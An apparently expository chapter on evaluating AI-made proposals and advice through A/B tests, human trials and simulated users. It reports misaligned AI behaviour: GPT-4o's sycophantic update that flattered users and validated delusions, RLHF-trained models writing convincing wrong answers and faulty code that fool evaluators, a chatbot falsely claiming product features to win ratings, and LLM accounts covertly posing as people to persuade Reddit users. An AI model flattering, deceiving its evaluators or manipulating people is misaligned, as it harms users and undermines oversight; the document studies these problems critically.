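Most product ideas fail to improve the metric they target. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft had a significant positive effect, a third had no significant effect and a third had a significant negative effect. Success rates elsewhere are lower, and the success rate affects how much to trust a positive test result.

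Imagine 1,000 ideas, of which 200 are real improvements. Tests with 80 per cent power detect 160 of them. The other 800 ideas do nothing, but 2.5 per cent of their tests, or 20, show a significant gain by chance. (The rate is 2.5 per cent instead of 5 because half of the false alarms are apparent losses.) Of the 180 positive results, 160 are real, which is 89 per cent. In general,

chance that a gain is real = power × prior / (power × prior + 0.025 × (1 − prior))

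where the prior is the share of ideas that work. With a prior of 10 per cent, the chance is 78 per cent. The table applies the formula to the success rates that Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer collected.

| Source of the success rate | Ideas that succeed | Chance a gain is real, 80% power | Chance a gain is real, 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 94% | 80% |
| Avinash Kaushik, a web analytics author | 20% | 89% | 67% |
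| Bing | 15% | 85% | 59% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 78% | 47% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 74% | 41% |

These rates are rough because companies count successes differently. The formula also assumes that every failed idea has no effect, but some are harmful. Harmful ideas rarely produce a significant gain, so the true chances are a little better than those in the table. Trying several versions of an idea makes the chances worse.

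A company with no record of its own on AI proposals could start from a prior of 10 or 20 per cent that a proposal will work. An LLM can write 50 proposals in an afternoon, but writing more of them doesn't make each one more likely to work. If all 50 were useless and the company tested each one properly, there would still be a 72 per cent chance of at least one statistically significant gain. Repeating the test for any winner before building on it takes little extra work and helps protect against such false positives.

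Small tests also exaggerate the effects they detect, a problem known as the winner's curse. In 2023, Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported that rounding the corners of square buttons raised clicks by 55 per cent, based on 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and their colleagues repeated the test on three large websites with between 1.9 and 2.9 million users each and found lifts of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 per cent, none significant. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns*, Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer (2026) describe a fourth repetition at a Russian wholesaler. They registered the metric and a 16-week duration in advance, and the groups of about 3.7 million users each matched the planned split. The share of users who added something to their cart changed by −0.07 per cent, well within the range expected by chance.

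Other popular design advice has also held up poorly in tests. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues, 2026) reports eight large tests of four common design changes, including one to the coupon-code field. All eight effects were substantially smaller than earlier claims. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. Even with a median of 2.4 million users, the tests lacked the power to measure revenue per user, so the researchers had to use surrogates such as clicks. An LLM trained on the earlier claims may well repeat them in its forecasts.

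### Two live tests of AI-made proposals

Meta offers advertisers an LLM that suggests rewrites of their ad text, and advertisers choose which to run, if any. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) compares two versions of this LLM. Meta trained the control version to imitate a curated set of ads. For the new version, AdLlama, Meta also trained a scoring model on historical ads that were identical except for their text, so that it learned which wording attracted more clicks. Meta then added a stage of training that steered AdLlama towards wording with high scores.

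For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to one of the two versions. AdLlama raised the share of ad views that led to a click by 6.7 per cent, from roughly 3.1 to 3.3 per cent (p = 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur in 3 per cent of tests if the two versions were equally good). The reported standard error implies a 95 per cent interval for the increase of about 0.7 to 13 per cent, so this is fair evidence that AdLlama helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more text variations, though not more ads.

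Both groups had an AI system, so the test doesn't show whether AI suggestions beat the advertisers' own writing. The test also measured clicks, the outcome that AdLlama's training had rewarded. The researchers acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, which were too rare to give a clear signal. Catchier text could attract people who click but buy nothing, so more clicks might not be an improvement for advertisers.

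The second example comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. In *A/B Agent*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026) built an LLM-based system that proposes changes to how the app ranks products, then uses the test results to propose the next version. Human experts could block a version that endangered the app but did not edit the proposals. Each version ran on 10 per cent of real traffic against an equally large control group. The table compares the five AI versions with the final version from human experts and gives confidence intervals in brackets.

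| Version | Change in sales value (primary metric) | Change in live-stream sales (a guardrail metric) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | +2.7% (−0.2 to 5.6) | −0.6% (−2.0 to 0.7) |
| AI 1 | +1.1% (−3.4 to 5.6) | −1.2% (−2.6 to 0.1) |
| AI 2 | +2.6% (0.2 to 4.9) | −1.1% (−2.5 to 0.2) |
| AI 3 | +2.9% (0.4 to 5.4) | −0.1% (−1.6 to 1.4) |
| AI 4 | +3.3% (1.4 to 5.1) | +0.3% (−0.8 to 1.4) |
| AI 5 | +4.8% (2.4 to 7.3) | +0.8% (−0.4 to 2.1) |

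The fifth version very probably raised sales in the part of the app under test. Jiang and colleagues also claim gains on all four guardrail metrics, but the interval for each one includes zero. Sales across the whole platform rose by 0.19 per cent, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.76, so some of the extra sales may have been sales that moved from other parts of the app.

The evidence that the AI system beat the experts is weaker still. Their final versions differ by 2.1 points, but if the reported intervals are 95 per cent intervals, the interval for the difference runs from about −1.6 to 5.9. Reporting the best of five versions also overstates the result on average because, as *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains, the version with the best observed result owes part of its lead to noise. Results rose steadily across the five versions, so luck is less likely to explain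 the whole gain. The AI system does seem to have been faster, taking eight days for five rounds, while the experts took 14 days for ten.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A well-run test can still lead to a bad decision if it measures the wrong outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. People at OpenAI, not an AI system, proposed the change, but the company tested it much as it would any other product change.

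The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one change added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes highly rated responses more likely. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the rating that had limited sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' interests.

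Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests with a small number of users, tracking thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers who had talked to it said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style and did not flag sycophancy. None of the pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy either, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable test results and the expert testers' impressions, and it launched the update.

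The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model flattered people and supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later wrote that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could pose risks to mental health.

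The A/B tests may have correctly shown that users liked the new model. But a person who is told that a poor business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up today and lose money next year, and the results include only the click. Using similar feedback for training and testing made this problem worse, because training had pushed the model towards behaviour that scored well in the test. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

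OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches when experts object, even if A/B tests look good. That seems sensible, though one case cannot show how often testers' doubts are justified. If testers feel that something is off before every launch, their doubts do little to show which launches to block. A company could check this by recording testers' doubts before each release and comparing them with what happens. It could also ask testers to name the behaviour that worries them so that someone can measure it.

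### Novelty, shared resources and small groups

A short test can also mislead because people react to novelty. Suppose an LLM recommends moving the search box in an app that people use every day. Searches rise by 10 per cent in the first week, as users notice the box, by 4 per cent in the second week and by 1 per cent from then on. A two-week test would show an average gain of 7 per cent. A short test can also understate a gain when regular users need time to find a button in its new place. Experimenters can check for both effects by comparing results for each week after a user's first exposure, or by keeping a small group on the old version for several months. This is less of a problem for the sign-up form, since most people complete it only once. Kuaishou's system tested each version for only one or two days, which is too short to tell whether shoppers would keep responding.

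An A/B test also assumes that one user's version doesn't affect another user's outcome. If the company's sales staff phone everyone who signs up, for example, the extra sign-ups from the short form lengthen the queue, and customers from both groups wait longer for a call and lose interest. Because the delay harms both groups equally, the comparison doesn't show it.

Competition between the groups can also make a new version look better than it is. If people click on a limited number of ads a day, some of AdLlama's extra clicks may have come from advertisers in the control group, and the gain would shrink once everyone had AdLlama. One remedy is to assign whole regions instead of individuals, so that people who affect each other see the same version. But a company may have millions of users and only 50 regions, so the test loses much of its statistical power.

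An average gain can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 5 per cent of visitors use screen readers, and the short form works badly with them. Their completion rate falls from 40 to 10 per cent, while everyone else's rises from 40 to 43. Overall completion still rises by about 1.4 points. With 2,400 visitors per group, about 120 in each would use a screen reader, which is enough to detect such a large fall if the company analyses their results separately. Detecting a five-point fall would take about 1,500 screen-reader users in each group, and therefore more than 30,000 visitors per group. The company should decide in advance which types of user it will check, because checking dozens of them will produce false alarms.

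Some harms are too rare for an A/B test of practical size to detect. If a chatbot update seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a test with 10,000 users would include about one case, and probably nobody would notice it. OpenAI said in April 2025 that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the same rate would harm 50,000 of them. To find such a problem before launch, testers have to look for it deliberately, for example by writing conversations in which a user describes a delusion and checking how the model responds.

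## Trials in which people act on AI advice

An A/B test of a sign-up form measures what happens after the company has built the form. But AI advice often goes to someone who has to understand it, decide whether to follow it and carry it out, and any of these steps can go wrong. Several groups of researchers have compared how good such advice looked at first with what happened when people used it.

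### Approval before the outcome is known

Many LLMs learn partly from people's first impressions, as GPT-4o did from thumbs-up clicks. This training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually relies on a reward model, a second model that learns to predict people's ratings. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one, the training rewards both equally.

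*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects the people who check the answers. The study used two small LLMs, each trained for one task. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, after seeing the LLM's choice and its argument for it. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The table shows how often these evaluators approved wrong answers.

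| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF hardly changed how often the LLMs were right. In the programming task, training had rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in a larger set, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly tried a few simple cases. After training, some faulty programs passed every test the students wrote. The trained LLM's faulty programs also had more complicated logic, which made their errors harder to find by reading. The students missed errors even though they spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

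An evaluator's approval therefore became weaker evidence of correctness. Suppose an LLM writes 100 programs, half of them correct, and a student approves 80 per cent of the correct ones, or 40 programs. At the false-approval rate before RLHF, the student also approves 15 faulty programs, so 73 per cent of the approved programs are correct. At the rate after RLHF, the student approves 24 faulty programs, so 63 per cent of the approved programs are correct.

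The effect may be smaller in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the LLM had seen only the beginning of each passage during training. For 86 to 88 per cent of the questions, that was too little to determine the answer. The reward model hadn't seen the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with full passages and a newer LLM, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

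They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and the newer LLM may explain some of the improvement. Even with the shortened passages, its accuracy did not fall during training as the original model's had. It is still unclear how much RLHF itself makes wrong answers more convincing. But even before RLHF, the evaluators in the original study approved 30 to 47 per cent of the wrong answers with the passage or the program in front of them.

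### Feedback after the consequences

People might judge advice better after seeing its results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish foresight feedback from hindsight feedback. Users give foresight feedback as a rating right after a conversation, so it depends on what they expect to happen. They give hindsight feedback after they have seen the outcome.

For example, a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution asks a shop's chatbot which of three models to buy. The chatbot wrongly says that the cheapest one has 8K, and the pleased customer gives the chatbot a high rating. That rating is added to the training data before the television arrives.

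In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback estimate different quantities:

foresight value = E[*U*, given what the user believes after the conversation]

hindsight value = E[*U*, given a simulated state of the world]

Here *U* is the benefit to the user, and E is its average over the possible outcomes. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the customer too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value, because the simulation works out what the customer gets without using the chatbot's claims. Those claims affect only what the customer buys, so the chatbot gets a high hindsight value only if its advice leads to a good purchase.

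Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome with an LLM because exposing raters to real consequences would be expensive and sometimes unethical. Even an inaccurate simulation can remove the chatbot's incentive to mislead, provided its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. But a simulation that always overrated one brand could teach the chatbot to recommend that brand.

The researchers first trained chatbots on simulated shoppers. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. A shopper who bought a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. One chatbot trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its shoppers' average score was −0.71. When the same model was trained on hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41, but the average score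 was 0.18.

They then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to a chatbot trained with one of the two kinds of feedback. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and all participants gave a second rating. Buyers could keep the product or return it, and these choices determined the regret rate.

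| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference in actual benefit between the two chatbots was large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but a shop that compared them by their first ratings would have judged them equal. However, the participants weren't spending their own money, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, and the only consequence was learning whether a product had one feature. Real purchases can disappoint people in more ways, and buyers may take months to discover them.

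Liang and colleagues also show that a follow-up of *N* periods misses at most γ^(*N*+1) of the largest possible difference in benefit, where each period counts for a fraction γ of the one before. With γ = 0.9, a follow-up of ten periods could miss up to 31 per cent, and one of 30 periods up to 4 per cent.

People can't tell from hindsight what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In one simulated conversation, a chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended a $950 dishwasher with adjustable racks and didn't mention a $770 one that also had them. A customer who learned only that the expensive dishwasher had the right racks would be satisfied. To measure the effect of the omission, researchers would need to compare these customers with others who received different advice.

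### Research ideas before and after execution

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) made such a comparison with research proposals in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, experts had scored ideas for new ways of prompting LLMs, some from human researchers and others from an LLM system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the new study, 43 researchers each chose a topic and received a random idea on it without being told its source. Nineteen carried out a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They spent an average of 103 hours building the method, running the experiments and writing a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing who had proposed the idea.

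The table gives the average scores out of ten.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone had tried the ideas, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures, but afterwards they scored lower on all four. Their scores fell significantly further than those of the human ideas, which is good evidence that the first reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones.

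The evidence that the human ideas were better in the end is much weaker. None of the final differences is statistically significant when each project has one average score. Most become significant when each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence about AI ideas in general.

People spent an average of 94 hours carrying out each AI idea and 113 hours on each human idea. This difference could explain part of the drop, although reviewers judged that both groups followed the original ideas about equally well and wrote code of similar quality. The results may not hold for newer LLMs or for research that takes longer than three months.

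Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, which may be the more worrying result for a person with a list of proposals. The AI ideas that had most excited the first reviewers tended to excite the later reviewers less. Choosing the highest-scoring proposal would therefore have been a poor way to find the best project.

### Medical advice for the public

Members of the public who ask an LLM about a headache have much less knowledge with which to judge its answer than expert researchers have when judging an experiment. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of patients with everyday symptoms. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they thought relevant. The researchers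 randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group, which served as the control, used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often that of the National Health Service.

Doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and a separate group had listed the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs and then had an LLM play the patient and consult the other models.

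| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the LLMs | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the LLMs | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used an LLM. If LLM users succeeded in at most 34.5 per cent of cases, the control group succeeded in at most about 48 per cent. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care, and most participants in every group chose wrongly.

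Anyone who had tested the models alone would have expected them to help. Tests with simulated patients would have been less misleading but still too optimistic. They also failed to show which scenarios would cause trouble, because how well simulated patients named conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the LLMs were old by the time the study appeared. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the tested models already named a relevant condition almost every time they were given the whole scenario. More medical knowledge doesn't necessarily make a model better at drawing information out of people. The participants also read about symptoms instead of feeling them. A person in pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and ask a worse question.

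### Business advice with money at stake

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month experiment in which entrepreneurs in Kenya acted on AI advice in their own businesses. The researchers recruited 640 entrepreneurs and randomly gave some of them a business assistant that ran on GPT-4, then compared revenues and profits. According to Columbia Business School, the businesses ranged from farms and restaurants to clothing shops and internet cafés.

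*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* did not detect an average effect of an AI assistant on entrepreneurs' performance, but the effect seemed to depend on how well their businesses had been doing at the start. In a later version of the paper, the assistant made the weaker performers do almost 10 per cent worse, while the stronger ones may have gained more than 15 per cent. The loss was about 8 per cent in another version, so these figures depend somewhat on the analysis.

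If the two groups were the same size, a loss of 10 per cent and a gain of 15 would average to a gain of 2.5 per cent. Small businesses' revenues vary so much that a trial with 640 of them could easily miss a gain that small. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the advice had no effect and was safe to hand out, when it may have lowered the weaker businesses' performance by 10 per cent.

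As in A/B tests, estimates for subgroups are less certain than the overall average. Here, the evidence that the two groups differ is stronger than the evidence for the exact gain or loss in either group. A company that wants to offer a similar assistant should repeat the comparison with new customers.

### Clinicians' errors and patients' outcomes

In medicine, AI advice can improve clinicians' decisions without measurably improving patients' health. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health uses in its clinics in Nairobi. The tool uses an LLM from OpenAI to check the clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes, but the clinician makes the decisions. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with those who did not.

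Independent doctors reviewed records from a sample of visits and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. When staff later contacted the patients, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The study was probably too small to be conclusive. Detecting a fall from 4.3 to 3.8 per cent takes about 25,000 patients in each group by the formula for A/B tests, and the whole study had fewer than that. Even a large drop in errors might change few outcomes, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, and many errors do no lasting harm.

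The reviewers' count of errors is therefore a surrogate for patients' recovery. It is more sensitive, but further from what patients care about. It also depends on the written record. AI Consult warns clinicians about incomplete notes, so some visits may look better on paper even though the care was the same. OpenAI, which supplied the model, also helped run the study. The results are encouraging evidence that clinicians make fewer mistakes with AI Consult, but they don't show that their patients get better more often.

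Korom and colleagues write that the results also depended on fitting the tool into the clinicians' routine and actively encouraging them to use it. A clinic that only installed the same software might see less benefit.

### Where good advice gets lost

In the UK medical trial, the LLMs named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when they saw the full scenario, but in only 66 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model, when they talked with participants. Participants then included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of their final answers. Some of this drop happened because the LLM didn't have the information it needed, but more of it happened after the LLM had made a useful suggestion.

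Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant knew important details but left them out of the first message. In seven of those 16, the participant supplied more later, sometimes because the LLM had asked. A doctor would normally ask for such details, because patients don't know which symptoms matter. Wording also mattered when people did describe the symptoms. Two participants sent very similar messages about a bleed around the brain, and the LLM told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

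Newer models still struggle to ask for the right facts. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026), GPT-5.5 diagnosed 181 stored cases by requesting one piece of information at a time. After 12 requests, it was right in 52.5 per cent of cases. When it could see the completed case without the diagnosis and choose the most useful facts, diagnoses based on those facts were right in 77.3 per cent.

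About 41 per cent of the model's early requests produced nothing new, either because it had already asked or because the case contained no answer. But this doesn't account for the whole gap. After six requests, the model still did 29 percentage points worse than it would have with the same number of well-chosen facts. The study had no patients, so it doesn't show how people would have answered. It does suggest that an LLM may never ask about some important facts, even if the user waits for it to.

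People also don't always choose the right advice to follow. In the medical trial, the LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 39 per cent were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Some seem to have relied on tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In Kenya, Otis and colleagues found that the gap between strong and weak performers came from which advice they selected and how they put it into practice, not from the questions they asked or the advice they received.

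Partial uptake also makes a trial harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gives pricing advice to half of its shopkeepers. Forty per cent of them follow it, and their profits rise by 10 per cent as a result, while the others carry on as before. The average gain among everyone who received the advice is then 4 per cent. Dividing by the uptake recovers the effect on those who followed it:

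effect on followers = average effect / share who follow = 4% / 0.4 = 10%

This works only if receiving the advice changes nothing for the people who ignore it. Comparing followers with everyone else would be misleading, because shopkeepers who follow advice may also have more money to invest. Because the average effect is smaller, the trial must also be bigger. By the A/B test formula, a trial with 40 per cent uptake needs about six times as many shopkeepers as one in which everybody follows the advice.

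A company deciding whether to give the advice to all its shopkeepers needs the 4 per cent figure, because many of them will ignore the advice next time too. The 10 per cent figure is more relevant to a shopkeeper who has already decided to follow the advice, though their shop may differ from those of the shopkeepers who followed it in the trial.

Other problems appear only when someone follows the advice. When reviewers saw only the proposals for the research ideas, they often wrote that a project would be exciting if the experiments worked, and they seldom mentioned missing comparisons with earlier methods. After the projects were carried out, they noticed those omissions. They could also see that one method hardly beat a simple prompt and that another used a great deal of computing power.

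Six of the 24 AI ideas called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. None of the ideas from humans needed that change. For one of the six, reviewers had been excited early on largely because the plan included human judges. Leaving out all six projects did not alter the main findings, so impractical plans explain only a small part of the drop in scores.

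A company can find some of these problems by trying one piece of advice on a small scale before a full trial. For example, if its sales software rejects any customer without a phone number, a developer will discover this on the first day of building the four-field form. During the trial, the company should record what users told the LLM, what it advised and what they did. If the results are poor, the company could then have the LLM ask better questions, or help users choose among its suggestions, instead of switching to a different model with the same problems.

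### Consent and harm

In trials of AI advice, people have to act on suggestions that may be wrong. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been experimenting on the forum's members without their knowledge. Over several months, the researchers had posed as ordinary members and posted more than 1,700 comments written by LLMs.

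Some of these accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, an LLM first guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history so it could tailor the argument to them. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. According to the researchers' draft, the comments were three to six times as likely as human ones to change someone's mind.

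The researchers argued that the test would have been unrealistic if people had known about it, and that society needs to know how persuasive LLMs are before malicious groups use them. They also said they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. The first argument has some merit, because people who know that a comment comes from an AI system may resist it, so a test on them could underestimate the danger.

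But researchers can conceal which comments are AI-written without concealing the experiment. The Zurich team could have invited volunteers to a separate forum, told them that some participants might be LLMs, and revealed which ones at the end. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using old posts downloaded from the same forum, without writing to its members. Either approach would have been less realistic. But the outcry over the Zurich experiment led the researchers not to publish their results, so the public gained little reliable knowledge from a study that put forum members at risk.

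There is also a strong ethical argument for experiments. An organisation that gives untested advice to all its users exposes more people to possible harm than a trial would, and without a comparison group it may never notice the harm. If the assistant in Kenya had been released without a trial to every small business that wanted it, the weaker ones might have lost money without anyone knowing why. In such cases, forgoing a trial protects people only if the organisation also decides not to launch.

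That argument depends on what would happen otherwise. Penda Health could reasonably compare clinicians with and without AI Consult because it wanted to use the tool and didn't know how much it would help. The University of Zurich had no plans to send fake trauma counsellors to the forum's members outside the experiment, so without it the members would have received no comments from the researchers. The possible benefit to society might justify asking members to take part, but not denying them the chance to refuse.

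How much consent a trial needs should depend on what it does to people. Showing some visitors a form with four fields and others a form with eight involves little risk and no deception, and few people would expect the company to ask first. Asking could also distort the result, because those who agree may be more patient with forms. But when a trial gives advice about health, money or personal crises, people should know that they are in a trial, that the advice may be wrong, and that they can leave without losing their usual service. Someone independent should also review the plan, because the company that stands to profit from the advice is a poor judge of whether the risk is acceptable.

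Researchers can often avoid the danger in early trials. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and recommend moving to more realistic conditions only once LLMs succeed in the scenarios. The shoppers in the hindsight study made imaginary purchases. Such trials can't show that advice will work in real life, but advice that fails in them isn't ready for people who could be harmed by following it.

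When a trial affects people's lives, the organisers should decide in advance how much harm would make them stop, and check for it separately in the groups most at risk. A rule based on the average would probably not have stopped the Kenyan trial, because the stronger businesses' gains offset the weaker ones' losses. Organisers should also consider people who never agreed to take part. A clinician can consent to using an AI tool, but it is the patient who receives the treatment. Likewise, if a shopkeeper chooses to try a new pricing strategy and it fails, an assistant in the shop could lose working hours.

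## Simulated users and AI forecasts of test results

Testing the sign-up form on simulated users would take an afternoon instead of two weeks of live traffic, and no real visitor would see a bad design. The result is useful only if the simulated visitors respond to the short form as people would. Hullman, Broska and colleagues write that researchers have little guidance on when such simulations support valid conclusions about human behaviour (*This human study did not involve human subjects*, 2026). Several groups have compared simulations with experiments whose results they already knew.

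### How an LLM stands in for users

*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) describes a simulator used at Amazon. It receives a persona (who the user is), a context (what the user sees) and a task (what the user must decide). In the paper's example, the persona is a 35-year-old who shops often and likes electronics. One banner offers free shipping on orders over $25, the other offers members 20 per cent off, and the LLM predicts whether this person clicks. A simulated test of the sign-up form would need similar inputs.

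| Input | Sign-up form |
|---|---|
| Persona | A bookkeeper at a ten-person firm who arrived from a search advert |
| Context, control arm | The form with eight fields |
| Context, treatment arm | The form with four fields |
| Task | Does this visitor complete the form? |
| Outcome | 1 for yes, 0 for no |

If 250 of 500 simulated visitors complete the long form and 300 of 500 complete the short one, the simulated treatment effect is ten percentage points.

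A simulation can also show the same simulated person both versions, because an LLM can answer each time without any memory of the other version. A live test cannot do this properly, since someone who has just filled in the long form is no longer a new visitor. Using the same simulated people in both arms removes the differences between the two groups, which made the standard errors about 2.4 times smaller in Hut and Masoero's tests.

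Some systems instead show an agent both versions of a form together and ask which is better. The agent then judges the design, whereas a real visitor sees only one version and doesn't know the other exists. Other systems skip the role-play and ask the LLM to forecast the completion rate.

### Why more simulated users may not help

Hut and Masoero split the error of a simulation into two parts:

simulated effect − true effect = approximation error + subsampling error

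The approximation error is the error that would remain if the LLM simulated every user in the experiment. The subsampling error arises because it simulates only some of them. Suppose the short form really raises the completion rate by one point, but the LLM would show a gain of six points if it simulated every user and shows a gain of eight with a sample of 500. The total error is seven points, of which five are approximation error and two are subsampling error.

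With 50,000 simulated visitors, the estimate would settle near six points and come no closer to one. The confidence interval would also narrow around six, because it reflects only the subsampling error, so a company that keeps adding simulated users can become more certain of a wrong answer.

Part of the approximation error comes from the persona. A real visitor's decision may depend on their mood or what they came to do, and the company's records contain neither. Even a perfect model of human behaviour would make mistakes without this information. The rest of the error comes from the LLM, which may misjudge how people with a given profile behave.

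### How often simulations pick the winner

Hut and Masoero simulated 67 comparisons from past marketing tests on a large e-commerce service. The tests had measured how changes to text, images or layout affected clicks. For each comparison, they ran 1,000 agents, each matched to a real customer who had taken part. The simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70 per cent of comparisons, with a standard error of six percentage points.

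A second measure, sign overlap, also takes confidence into account. For each comparison, Hut and Masoero estimated the probability that the new version was better, once from the real data and once from the simulation. Sign overlap is 1 minus the average gap between these probabilities, and was 0.70. They give 0.50 as the score for random guessing, but a forecaster who gave every new version a 50 per cent chance would have scored at least 0.61, because about a third of the real results were inconclusive.

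Launch alignment measures whether the simulation and the real data lead to the same verdict: launch, harmful or inconclusive. They agreed in 41 per cent of comparisons, while random guessing among the three would agree in 33 per cent. The standard error was six points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The simulated effects were so large that the simulation seldom produced an inconclusive verdict, even when the real test did.

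*SimAB* (Rieder, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses less information about users. It takes a goal, such as more sign-ups, and screenshots of both versions of a page. One LLM invents personas suited to the page, and another plays each persona and votes for one version or neither. Voting stops once the lead is statistically significant.

The researchers tried SimAB on 47 past tests that had all produced significant results with real users. It reached a conclusion on 45 of them, and 30 of those conclusions (67 per cent) were correct.

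| | New version had won | Old version had won |
|---|---|---|
| SimAB chose the new version | 22 | 9 |
| SimAB chose the old version | 6 | 8 |

SimAB did only slightly better than always picking the new version, which would have been right in 28 of the 45 tests (62 per cent), two fewer than SimAB. It recognised only eight of the 17 new versions that lost, although one company that tried it valued it for rejecting bad ideas quickly. Of the 14 new versions it rejected, six had won with real users.

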